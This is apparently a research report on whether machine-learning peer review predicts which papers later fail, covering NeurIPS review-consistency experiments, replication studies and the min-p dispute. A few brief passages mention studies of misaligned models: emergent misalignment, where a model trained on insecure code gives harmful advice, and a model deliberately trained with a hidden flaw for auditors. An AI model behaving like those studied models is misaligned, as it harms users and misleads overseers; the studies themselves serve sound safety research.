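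The researchers then trained small models to write criticisms and rewarded them for two things. Precision, P, is the share of a model's criticisms that are sound and substantive. Recall, R, is the share of the sound and substantive criticisms in the collection that the model also makes. The reward combines them:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Suppose a model makes five criticisms of a paper. Three are sound and substantive, and the five together cover two of the six good criticisms already on file. The model's precision is 0.6 (3/5), its recall is 0.33 (2/6), and its reward is 0.43. Writing one safe criticism would give high precision but low recall, and listing every conceivable complaint would give high recall but low precision, so neither would earn a high reward.

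The resulting model, PaperCritic, has only 4 billion parameters but outperformed the frontier models it was compared with on ICLR papers. The training also improved its reviews of *Nature*-family papers. However, the reward measures recall against a collection of flaws that human reviewers or GPT-5.2 had spotted, so a model that found any other flaw could gain precision but no recall. PaperCritic's score is therefore a better measure of how well it recovers known criticisms than of whether it can find errors that everyone missed.

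## Whether reviews predict later failure

Reviews would help later readers most if they showed which of a paper's claims were likely to fail. To do that, they must depend mainly on the paper rather than on who reviewed it. NeurIPS has twice tested whether they do by giving the same papers to two separate committees.

### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two independent committees judge each one. Their successors repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results of the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports those of the second.

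| Measure | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Share expected if committees had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.586 |

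The committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, but if NeurIPS had rerun its reviewing with different people, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected.

Many of the split decisions in 2021 were close. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs involved what had happened, and in 48% of the answers the chairs said the paper could have been either accepted or rejected. If splits in which at least one decision was narrow count as agreement, the share of split decisions falls from 23% to 16%. But on 24 papers the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 for talks or spotlights, the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

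Discussion among reviewers barely increased agreement between the two committees. The correlation between their scores was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 at the end. Some authors replied only to the committee that had scored their paper higher, which may have increased disagreement on a few decisions.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores to estimate how often new reviewers would have changed ICLR's decisions. Huang separated the variation in scores that a paper's reviewers shared from the variation specific to each reviewer, then simulated second committees. By this estimate, the decision would have changed for 20–25% of papers in each year from 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. The true figure may be higher, because when Huang adjusted the simulation to match NeurIPS 2021, the simulated committees disagreed on 21.9% of papers, whereas the real committees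 had disagreed on 26.6% of those not withdrawn.

### How disagreement limits prediction

If a committee's score combines a judgement that any competent committee would share with noise that depends on who the reviewers were, the score's reliability is the fraction of its variance that comes from the shared judgement. The correlation between two independent committees' scores for the same papers estimates this fraction, because the shared judgement is all the scores have in common.

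If the noise is unrelated to whether a paper's claims later fail, then:

correlation(score, outcome) = correlation(shared judgement, outcome) × √reliability

No correlation can exceed 1, so the score's correlation with any outcome is at most the square root of the score's reliability. For the 2021 committees, that limit is √0.586, or 0.77. A single reviewer's score is less reliable because it isn't averaged with others. Huang calculates from the same experiment that one reviewer's score has a reliability of about 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers, or 0.32 if it had three. Those reliabilities limit the correlation to 0.51 and 0.57, respectively.

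Disagreement among reviewers does not by itself rule out prediction, since a correlation of 0.77 would still make reviews an excellent predictor. But scores could reach that limit only if the reviewers' shared judgement matched exactly what makes claims fail, and they may instead agree about which papers are novel or well written. Re-tests can also go wrong, which lowers the limit further. If re-tests had a reliability of 0.6, a figure invented for illustration, the limit would be √(0.586 × 0.6), or 0.59.

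Reviewers can differ widely on the same interpretability paper. Alice Rigg compiled a public list of ICLR 2025 submissions with their ratings, which could be 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders", by Gao, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, received 3, 10, 8, 8 and 10, and ICLR accepted it for an oral presentation. If the conference had assigned only three of those five reviewers, the average could have been as low as 6.3 or as high as 9.3.

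That paper is an extreme case, but large gaps are common on the list. Of the first 95 papers with ratings, 21 had ratings at least five points apart. On ICLR's scale, a gap that large means one reviewer favoured rejection and another acceptance. Rigg chose the papers by keyword and personal interest, so they are not a fair sample of interpretability research. The list also does not show whether the ratings predate the rebuttals.

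The limit also matters for AI reviewers, which researchers often evaluate by how well they predict human scores. Nihar Shah objected to this practice in slides for a NeurIPS 2025 talk, because the scores are subjective and biased. Giving more weight to good reviews would not easily solve the problem, since people are poor judges of which reviews are good. In a randomised trial that Shah described, researchers using a seven-point scale rated the original reviews 3.73 on average and copies padded with useless text 4.29.

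### Scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence checked whether its review scores had predicted the papers' citation counts. They used the logarithm of those counts so that a few famous papers would not dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones.

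The difference may be partly statistical. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken any correlation. The rejected group also excludes nearly half of the rejected papers, because Cortes and Lawrence could not find them online. But some of the reviewers' misjudgements were large. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

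Reviewers' confidence had a correlation of 0.25 with the citations of accepted papers, and predicted them better than reviewers' scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to use.

Citation counts are a poor measure of whether a paper is correct. A broken defence may be cited often by the people who broke it or who use it as a warning, while a sound but dull result may not be cited at all. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) links the severity of reviews to a paper's influence, which is likewise a poor measure of correctness.

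### Scores, specific criticisms and fatal flaws

A low score does not necessarily mean that a reviewer thought a paper's claims were false. In 2014, NeurIPS told reviewers to give a 1, the lowest score, to a paper that was "Trivial or wrong or known", so a correct but already known result could get a 1. Scores may also mean different things in different subjects. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) analysed 48,800 papers and found that their topics helped predict acceptance even after accounting for score and year. The statistical evidence was modest in one of its stricter tests, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a 6 for a safety paper equals a 6 for a computer vision paper.

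Specific criticisms are more promising, because readers can check them against a paper's claims. The reliability limit also applies only partly to them. Suppose four reviewers give a paper an 8 and a fifth gives it a 3 after finding an error in the main proof. Averaging the scores treats the 3 as noise, although it is the only score that reflects the error. The limit rests on the assumption that such deviations are unrelated to the outcome, which is false in this case.

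The 2021 experiment gives some idea of how often this happens. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw, such as "an error in a major result that cannot easily be fixed". It rejected four papers for such flaws after one committee had accepted them, one as a spotlight. The committees disagreed about whether flaws in two more papers were fatal, and NeurIPS accepted both on conditions the committees set jointly. In an ordinary year, only one committee would have reviewed each paper, and the four fatal flaws might have gone unnoticed.

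Fatal flaws were therefore at issue in only six of the 203 split decisions. This doesn't show that such flaws are rare among submissions, because the count excludes those that led both committees to reject a paper and those that neither noticed.

Some evidence also suggests that reviewers flag different things. In the same experiment, one committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the committees agreed more often than chance would predict, though not by much. The correlation between their flags works out to about 0.11, which would limit the flags' correlation with any outcome to about 0.33. Ethics may be harder to agree on than missing baselines, but Kim and colleagues' study of *Nature*-family papers also found that different human reviewers seldom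 made the same criticisms.

Low overlap between reviewers' criticisms means that a paper's record depends heavily on who reviewed it. It does not prove that the criticisms are poor, since two reviewers who flag different flaws can both be right. Researchers could measure how much the record of methodological flaws depends on the reviewers, because both sets of reviews are public for the nearly 300 duplicated papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2021.

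Even a correct criticism may have little bearing on whether the main claim holds. *The hard part isn't noticing when papers are bad*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, argues that every paper has questionable methods if readers look closely enough, and that critics should separate objections that are fatal to the core claim from the rest. The researcher often concludes after investigating further that a paper with serious methodological problems is right anyway.

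Reviewers can't always tell in advance whether a flaw is fixable or fatal. When they object that a defence hasn't been tested against an adaptive attack, they are pointing to missing evidence, and the flaw is fatal only if the defence fails once someone runs the attack. With an error in a proof, a reviewer may be able to tell from the paper alone whether the theorem can be saved. A study of prediction would need to record these two kinds of criticism separately.

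### The base-rate problem

How informative a flag is also depends on the base rate, the share of all papers of a given kind whose claims later fail. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences from ICLR 2018 relied on masked gradients and failed at least partly. Someone who knew nothing else about a similar defence could already estimate its chance of failure at 7/9, or 78%.

Now suppose that reviewers flag a weak test in 60% of the defences that fail and in 50% of those that survive. Both rates are invented, since nobody has measured them. The chance that a flagged defence fails is:

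(7/9 × 0.6) / (7/9 × 0.6 + 2/9 × 0.5) = 0.467 / (0.467 + 0.111) = 0.81

A reviewer's flag raises the estimated chance that a defence will fail only from 78% to 81%. In a group of 90 such defences, 70 would fail and 20 would survive. Reviewers would flag 42 of the failures and 10 of the survivors, so 42 of the 52 flagged defences would fail. Of the 38 without a flag, 28 would also fail, so the absence of a flag lowers the estimate only to 74%.

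Predicting that flagged defences fail and the others survive would be right for 58% of the group (42 failures and 10 survivors). This is less accurate than predicting that every defence fails, which would be right for 78%.

A high failure rate among flagged papers can therefore reflect a field in which most claims fail. Comparing the flag rates for failures and survivors is more informative. The table below adds a second hypothetical flag, which reviewers raise on 60% of failures and 10% of survivors, and a field in which 10% of claims fail.

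| Share of all claims that fail | Chance of failure after the weak flag (60% and 50%) | Chance of failure after the strong flag (60% and 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 81% | 95% |
| 10% | 12% | 40% |

In the second field, even the strong flag would be wrong more often than right. Replicators could still use it to decide where to look first, but readers could not treat a flagged paper as refuted.

Safety papers have no single base rate of later failure. Defences against adversarial examples have failed unusually often, and rates elsewhere vary with the field and what counts as success. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite large replication projects that reproduced 36% of tested results in psychology and 61% in experimental economics.

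### Which machine learning papers replicate

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) is the most direct study of this question in machine learning. Raff tried to implement the methods of 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. He generally counted an attempt as a success if at least 75% of the paper's claims held up, and 162 papers (63.5%) were reproducible by that standard.

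Raff then tested 26 features of the papers for a relationship with success. Ten had one.

| Related to success | No significant relationship |
|---|---|
| Readability | Publication venue |
| Whether authors answered questions | Type of venue, such as workshop or journal |
| Complete details of the method's settings | Whether authors released code |
| Number of tables (more was better) | Year of publication |
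| Number of equations (fewer was better) | Number of proofs |

Raff's features did not include review scores. The nearest substitute is the venue, since some venues are much harder to get into than others, but it made no significant difference to reproducibility. That is weak evidence against the idea that stricter reviewing selects more reproducible papers. Raff warns that the choice of papers may have affected this result, since many were chosen out of personal interest or were already well known.

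Readability had the strongest relationship with success, but Raff measured it by how many readings it took to produce an implementation, so nobody could have rated a paper before trying to implement it. Raff also succeeded far more often when authors answered questions, with 22 of 26 papers compared to one of 24 when they did not.

These findings suggest that reviewers' complaints about unclear algorithms and missing settings, which are common at ICLR, might predict failed replications better than complaints about novelty. But a failed replication usually means that the paper left something out, and Raff rarely suspected that a result was false. An unclear paper can still be correct, while the error-correcting codes defence was described clearly enough for others to break it. The complaints that predict failed replication may therefore differ from those that predict refutation.

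One person, Raff, also made all 255 attempts. Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster and had no success with papers on fairness. Someone with other skills might have failed on different papers.

Reproducibility challenges spread the work among more people, but participants usually choose the papers. Participants in the NeurIPS 2019 challenge signed up to reproduce 173 papers, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020). *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) compares that with the conference's 1,427 accepted papers, which means about 88% went unexamined. Many participants were students doing a course project. Their reports tend to describe which parts of a paper they could reproduce, which is more informative than a pass-or-fail verdict but harder to compare with reviews.

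*CORE-Bench* (2024) looked at the results of the 2022 challenge, which received 44 papers. Of these, 28 tried to reproduce work whose code and data were fully available, and 10 of those succeeded only in part. Having the code and data therefore did not guarantee the same results.

AI agents could make it practical to run such checks on whole conferences. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents one central result to reproduce from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. For papers with released code, data and trained models, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. The best rate fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model, and to 15% when it had to write the code as well.

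These rates depend more on the agents than on the papers. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of the allowed computing time, and the most common mistake was to write an implementation without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. None of the four agents used the strongest models of the time. Another replication agent, described in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), failed to replicate several results that its developers were confident in.

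NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so someone could compare them with the *RECLAIM* results. For now, such a study would mostly show which reviews predicted that an AI agent would struggle. It should become more informative as agents improve, since Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models can already do nearly all of *CORE-Bench*'s tasks, which involve rerunning code known to work. Human checks will still matter. At the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, the organisers re-verified every case in which an agent claimed to have shown that a paper was wrong.

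### Replications of safety papers

Safety research has had few systematic replications. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that independent replications are uncommon in AI generally and that researchers have little incentive to break published results.

Second Look Research ran a fellowship in the summer of 2026 to replicate empirical AI safety papers. In *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release*, the group reports that it replicated several influential results and extended some to newer models. For example, the results of Google's experiments on whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning still held for GPT-5.5, which is much more capable than the models in the original study. The group also found incomplete code, settings that differed from the published ones, and papers with no public code. It does not say how many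 attempts failed, so the report can't be used to estimate a base rate of failure.

Other reports are less encouraging. In *zroe1's Shortform*, the LessWrong user zroe1 described difficulty replicating several well-received safety papers. According to zroe1, one was "mostly false" and looked convincing only because of a very specific evaluation setup. The post does not name the papers, so readers cannot check the criticism or look for the papers' reviews.

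A failed replication can also reflect a change in method. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, a post on a personal site, tested for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. It didn't find the effect with QLoRA, a form of training that saves memory by compressing the model. Compression might have caused the difference, and one person's failed replication with one model is weak evidence against the original finding.

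Some replications come from the organisation that did the original work. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden flaw, as a test for auditors, and its *Alignment Science Blog* includes an open-source replication of that model. This lets outsiders study a similar model, but it is not an independent check. None of these efforts appears to have compared its results with the papers' reviews.

### Predicting failure from a paper's text

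A program might be able to predict failure from the paper itself, even if reviewers can't. *Automatically Finding and Categorizing Replication Studies* (de Ruiter, 2023) tested this on 178 papers from ReplicationWiki, a database of replications in the social sciences. Other researchers had successfully replicated 68 and failed to replicate the other 110. De Ruiter averaged the numerical codes for each paper's words and trained a simple classifier on these averages to separate the two groups.

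The classifier had an area under the curve of 0.543, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failed paper a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because there were so few papers, the 95% range is wide, about 0.46 to 0.63 by a standard approximation, and it includes chance.

The result is a poor guide to what a careful reader could do. Averaging the words discards their order, so "we tested the defence but not the detector" and "we tested the detector but not the defence" look the same. The classifier was also given only the papers, not their reviews, and none of the evidence came from the field of machine learning. Newer systems can read an argument more closely. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* (2026) describes a contest in which automated systems estimate the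 probability that a research claim will replicate in new data. A similar contest for safety papers could test whether adding the reviews improves the forecasts.

### Cases with known outcomes

Without a systematic study, the individual cases are the closest available evidence on safety papers. The table below sorts them by whether a reviewer flagged the decisive flaw, meaning the weakness that most undermined the paper's claim. "Unknown" covers private reviews and public reviews whose content was not checked.

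| Paper or group | Decisive flaw | Flagged? | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* | Inadequate attack on the detector | Flagged | Refuted |
| *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* | No adaptive attack | Flagged, as a question | Refuted |
| *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* | Tests may not isolate what a network learned | Flagged | Some conclusions qualified, random-weight test still in use |
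| Error-correcting codes defence | No adaptive attack | Unflagged | Refuted |
| Paper with planted errors | One major error in each version | Unflagged in most reviews | Errors known from the start |
| Ten other defences re-tested in 2020 | Weak or badly aimed attacks | Unknown | All performed worse than reported |
| Seven defences from ICLR 2018 | Masked gradients | Unknown | Six failed completely, one partly |
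| Defence at IEEE S&P 2024 | Error in the evaluation code | Unknown | Refuted |
| Contrast-consistent search | Loss fits many features besides truth | Unknown | Central argument refuted, paired texts still useful |
| Sparse autoencoders | Scores may not depend on what a model learned | Unknown | Evidence weakened, method not refuted |
| *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* | Some jumps depend on the metric | Unknown | Partly refuted |
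| "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" | Formula gives only an upper bound | Unknown | Formula corrected, comparisons of summaries unaffected |

Reviewers flagged the decisive flaw in two of the three refuted defences whose reviews are known, but three papers are too few to estimate a rate from.

A larger collection of failures would not solve the problem, because failed papers can show only how often reviewers flag claims that fail. The base-rate calculation also requires knowing how often claims fail and how often reviewers flag claims that hold up.

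Few reviews of the papers that held up are available for comparison. A reviewer of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* flagged its lack of theory, yet its approach became a standard way to train language models. The two ICLR 2018 defences that withstood re-testing would be a better comparison for the papers that failed, but the content of their reviews was not checked.

Knowing the outcome also affects how people read the reviews. The reviewer of *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* asked whether someone could attack the algorithm itself. That question looks like a warning now that the defence has been refuted, but it might have looked like routine curiosity if the defence had survived. Anyone coding reviews for a study would need to work without knowing which papers had failed.

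An accurate review can prevent the later failure that would have confirmed it. If a reviewer identifies a fatal flaw and the authors fix it, the published claim survives. If the conference instead rejects the paper, the authors may abandon it, and nobody will bother to refute it.

A fair study would start with all the safety papers submitted to a venue in one year, including rejected ones, and re-test a random sample regardless of their reviews. The sample size needed would depend on how much more often reviewers had flagged the papers that failed than the ones that survived. If they had flagged 60% of failures and 50% of survivors, a study would need about 390 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation. If the rates were 60% and 10%, fewer than 20 of each would be enough.

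zroe1 suggests that a junior researcher can confirm how solid a safety paper's results are in 10 to 25 hours. At that rate, the larger study would take 7,800 to 19,500 hours, or roughly four to eleven years of full-time work for one person. Designing adaptive attacks would take longer. The smaller study would need at most about 1,000 hours, and it would be enough to find out whether reviewers' flags are informative enough to be of much practical use.

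## How flawed papers are corrected and why few are retracted

To study whether reviews predict failure, researchers need a record of which papers failed. Journals keep part of that record by correcting or retracting papers. Machine learning conferences seldom do either. Most refutations of conference papers appear elsewhere, and readers of the original may never see them.

### What journals and conferences can do

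A journal's editors remain responsible for a paper after they publish it. If someone finds a serious mistake, the editors can attach a correction, publish the critic's comment, or retract the paper even if its authors object. In 2007, for example, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published a comment disputing an earlier paper on training classifiers with very large datasets.

A conference's organisers change from year to year, and their committee's work largely ends with the event. In their position paper on refutations, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the largest machine learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper, no way to attach a correction to one, and no power to make authors withdraw one. For the last claim they cite NeurIPS's 2025 guides for reviewers and area chairs, but those guides deal mainly with decisions on new submissions, so a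 rule on forced withdrawal could exist in another document.

Their own experience fits the argument, however. Schaeffer (2026) writes in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* that when they told the organisers of ICLR 2025 about problems with a prominent paper, the organisers suggested posting a comment on OpenReview.

Authors can withdraw their own papers, but Schaeffer and colleagues say this is unusual in machine learning after a conference accepts a paper, even when the authors admit a mistake. Withdrawing a submission before the decision is different, because there is no published paper to retract.

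### Why retraction is a poor measure of failure

In April 2026, Schaeffer reported knowing of no machine learning conference that had ever retracted an award-winning paper for unsupported claims or revoked its award. This claim covers only award-winning papers and comes from a critic of the conferences, but such a retraction would be hard to miss.

Some prize-winning papers have been open to challenge. An ICML 2022 Outstanding Paper claimed that developers could protect people's privacy by training models on a small synthetic summary of a dataset. Carlini and two colleagues replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline, and that one of the paper's proofs assumed something stronger than its conclusion. If Schaeffer is right about retractions, ICML has not withdrawn the paper or the award.

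A study that counted only retractions as failures would therefore make reviewers look much worse than they are. In the earlier example of a strong flag in a field where 10% of claims fail, reviewers flagged 150 of 1,000 papers and were right about 60 of them, or 40%. If the venue retracted only one of the 1,000 papers, at most one of the 150 flags would appear correct, or 0.7%. Journals also retract papers for reasons unrelated to false claims, such as plagiarism.

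### Comments, new papers and blog posts

Critics who can't get a paper corrected have several other ways to publish a refutation. The quickest is a blog post or social media thread, but no independent expert checks it and readers may not find it. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers, whose paper has nearly 14,000 citations. One of the paper's two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced, but a reader would have to piece this together from comments on several websites.

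Critics can also write a new research paper. Researchers disagree about model collapse, in which models perform worse when trained on data that earlier models generated. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), published at ICML, responded to warnings about collapse with experiments on three ways of using such data. New experiments also help critics answer the complaint that a refutation isn't novel.

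Reproducibility venues are more open to papers that only re-examine earlier work. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) publishes such papers, though its call for papers, *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2025*, required that TMLR accept them first. Schaeffer and colleagues object that these venues are less visible. They point to a critique in the online journal *Distill* that has 2% as many citations as the well-known paper on adversarial examples it critiques. Part of that gap is expected, because researchers who build on a paper cite it whether or not they have read its critics.

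At ICLR, critics can post a public comment beside the reviews, where readers of the paper might see it. An area chair can consider the comment if it arrives before the decision, but it carries little formal weight, as a dispute at ICLR 2025 shows.

### The overruled rejection

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) analysed model collapse in a simplified setting where a model learns to predict numbers from labelled examples. It found that as few as one synthetic example per thousand could stop larger training sets from improving performance.

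While ICLR was reviewing the paper, Schaeffer posted public comments alleging that the authors had deliberately left out earlier work that contradicted theirs. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the area chair then rejected the paper, but the conference overruled the area chair and made the paper a spotlight.

Schaeffer had a stake in the outcome, having co-written research arguing that collapse is avoidable if developers add synthetic data to real data instead of replacing the real data. In March 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues published the position paper "Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think". They acknowledge in their later paper on refutations that each anecdote in it probably has two sides.

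CSPaper, a website that covers computer science conferences, relayed a Chinese news report that is more favourable to the authors. In this version, every reviewer was positive, the area chair recommended rejection only because the paper did not cite a COLM 2024 paper, and the authors successfully contested the decision.

The two accounts describe the same sequence of events but differ on whether the omission was misconduct or just a missing reference. The reviews and meta-review were not checked, so it is unclear which account better describes the area chair's reasons. In either case, leaving out a citation can mislead readers about how widely a mathematical result applies, but it doesn't make the result false. The authors could fix the problem by discussing the earlier work, so overruling the rejection was defensible.

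### The min-p paper

Schaeffer and colleagues' main example of a paper that needed correction is *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which proposed min-p sampling, a way for language models to choose words. ICLR selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2025, and its review scores were the 18th highest at the conference. It relies on human ratings, benchmarks and a language model acting as judge, as many safety papers do, though it is not a safety paper itself.

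A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Basic sampling picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature makes them more equal, which adds variety but also lets in more nonsense. Other methods first discard unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%. Min-p keeps every token whose probability reaches a cutoff that depends on the most likely token:

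cutoff = chosen fraction × probability of the most likely token

Suppose the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p with a total of 90% keeps the first three. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 sets the cutoff at a tenth of the highest probability, which is 8% here, so it keeps only the first. If the probability were spread more evenly, with only 10% on the most likely token, the cutoff would fall to 1% and min-p would keep many more tokens.

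The critique of the min-p paper began with a Stanford doctoral student who spent three months trying to improve on min-p and concluded that selective reporting could make any sampling method look best. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) then re-examined all four kinds of evidence in the min-p paper.

| Evidence in the reviewed paper | Critics' main objection | The authors' revised version |
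|---|---|---|
| Human ratings favour min-p over top-p | Paper left out a third of the ratings, those for basic sampling | Adds the missing ratings and a second study |
| Min-p does best on benchmarks | No clear advantage when every method gets equal tuning | Keeps the claim and defends the comparison |
| A language model judge prefers min-p | Paper gave the higher of two scores for min-p and the lower of two for top-p | Gives the higher score for both |
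| 54,000 code repositories use min-p | Search for the term produced many false matches | Withdraws the figure and lists software that offers min-p |

The choice of scores in the third row made little difference. Top-p's win rate was 50.1% or 50.4%, depending on the choice, and min-p's was 52.0%, each with a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points.

### The contested human ratings

In the human evaluation, 54 people rated short stories from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. The stories were generated at each of three temperatures with a "high diversity" and a "low diversity" version of both top-p and min-p. In the reviewed paper, the authors wrote that min-p "consistently scored higher" than top-p "across all settings". They supported this with a single significance test on the pooled ratings from all settings.

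The pooled test included the low-diversity version of top-p, which discarded so many tokens that its stories scored only about 2 out of 10 for diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the high-diversity settings, one for each combination of two measures, three temperatures and two rival methods. Min-p was significantly better in five of them at the usual threshold of 0.05. Because a few of 12 tests can be significant by chance, the critics also applied a stricter threshold of 0.05/12, or about 0.004, which only one met.

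Min-p may still be better than the other methods. It had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, by 0.06 to 0.74 points, and the stricter threshold makes small differences hard to detect. The missing ratings are more damaging in the low-diversity settings, where basic sampling scored higher than min-p in four of six comparisons. The evidence is also weaker than the number of participants suggests, because everyone read the same three stories from each method in each setting, and three different stories might have produced a different ranking.

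Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second study. They had found that the first study's software applied the temperature after discarding unlikely tokens, which hid much of the difference between methods. With other software, stories generated with min-p in the high-diversity setting scored 6.0 for quality at a temperature of 2, compared with 1.4 for top-p and 1.3 for basic sampling. At a temperature of 1, all three methods scored between 7.2 and 7.3. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that min-p's advantage appeared mainly at temperatures that made the stories worse.

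Someone might still accept worse stories in return for more variety, but whether min-p provides more variety at a higher temperature in the high-diversity setting depends on one disputed score. Nguyen and colleagues reported a diversity score of 7.8 for min-p at a temperature of 2, the highest in the study. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated 5.8 from the published ratings, below the 6.6 that min-p scored at a temperature of 1. If 5.8 is correct, raising the temperature in that setting reduced both quality and variety.

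### The benchmark dispute

A method can get the best score on a benchmark because its authors tried more versions of it. If researchers try 20 settings of one method, ten of another and two of a third, and the 32 scores differ only by luck, the first method will have the best score 63% of the time (20 out of 32). Schaeffer and colleagues found similar imbalances in the tests with a language model judge, where min-p had about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as basic sampling.

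The critics then ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on nine models, each with and without further training to follow instructions. They tried 31 temperatures, used about 6,000 hours of processor time, and compared each method's best score from the same number of settings. The methods did about equally well. When the authors pointed out that the prompts were in the wrong format for some models, the critics repeated the tests, and min-p scored best for two models.

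Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing methods at the same temperature, because users often choose a temperature first. With Mistral 7B at a temperature of 1.5, min-p solved 18% of GSM8K problems and top-p less than 1%. At 0.7, min-p solved 35% and top-p 36%. The two teams were therefore answering different questions. Min-p helps someone who has already decided on a high temperature, but someone who wants correct answers would choose a low one, where the two methods perform about equally well.

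Some of the high-temperature results are also less impressive than they look. On GPQA, the test of expert-level science, Mistral 7B at a temperature of 2 scored 26% with min-p and 6% with top-p. Guessing would score about 25%, because each question has four options.

The critics' tests do not settle everything, because they measured only accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues also compared 20 settings of each method on accuracy and diversity together, and found that min-p offered better combinations of the two. This comparison covered only one model on one benchmark, but it bears more directly on the paper's main claim than accuracy alone does.

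### What reviewers missed and what happened next

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, three of the four reviewers and the area chair praised min-p's popularity, and the area chair wrote that it had an "extremely high impact". Schaeffer and colleagues found that the leading language model repositories had about 453,000 stars (a measure of popularity) combined, less than half the 1.1 million that the min-p paper attributed to projects using min-p.

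Schaeffer later called the figures "fabricated", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Both sides say the figures came from a careless search for the method's name.

Schaeffer also writes that no reviewer noticed the missing ratings or questioned the pooled test. We did not check the reviews to confirm this. A reviewer could have questioned the test from the paper alone, but would have had to open the data to see that ratings were missing.

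In a blog post with the same title as the critique, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), Schaeffer describes how the authors corrected *Turning Up the Heat*. They added the missing ratings on March 15, 2025, after the review process ended, and apparently did not tell the reviewers. They also posted a public comment about some of the changes, which Schaeffer considers incomplete. In the revised paper, they thank Schaeffer and Kazdan and no longer claim that min-p scored consistently higher in every setting. But they still conclude that min-p is better in both quality and diversity, and the abstract on ICLR's site still reports that human raters had a "clear preference" for min-p.

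Other researchers have since relied on the method. Schaeffer's 2026 post describes a NeurIPS 2025 prize-winning paper on how similar language models' answers are. The paper tested min-p to increase variety, found that 81% of pairs of answers were still very similar, and concluded that developers needed to change how they train models. The measurement may well be right, but one method's failure is weak evidence that no sampling method would work, and even weaker if min-p doesn't add variety in the first place.

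Conferences rejected the critique more than once, according to Schaeffer, and ICML referred it for an ethics review in 2026. Reviewers objected to its focus on a single paper, said its proposed standards were already well known, and suggested a reproducibility venue instead. Schaeffer sees this as a double standard, since ICLR gave the original paper an oral presentation. The critique's title and its description of the adoption figures as "preposterous" may also have put reviewers off. Outsiders can't easily judge the rejections, because ICML publishes the reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree.

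### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, and they offer the min-p critique as a sample submission. Reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous and constructive, addressed a paper's central claims, and changed the field's understanding of influential work. Researchers whose work was criticised would take part in the review, and the conference would link an accepted critique to the original paper. Researchers could also submit corrections to their own papers.

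The link would let someone who finds the original also find the critique, which the existing routes do not ensure. The conference would not have to decide who was right or retract anything.

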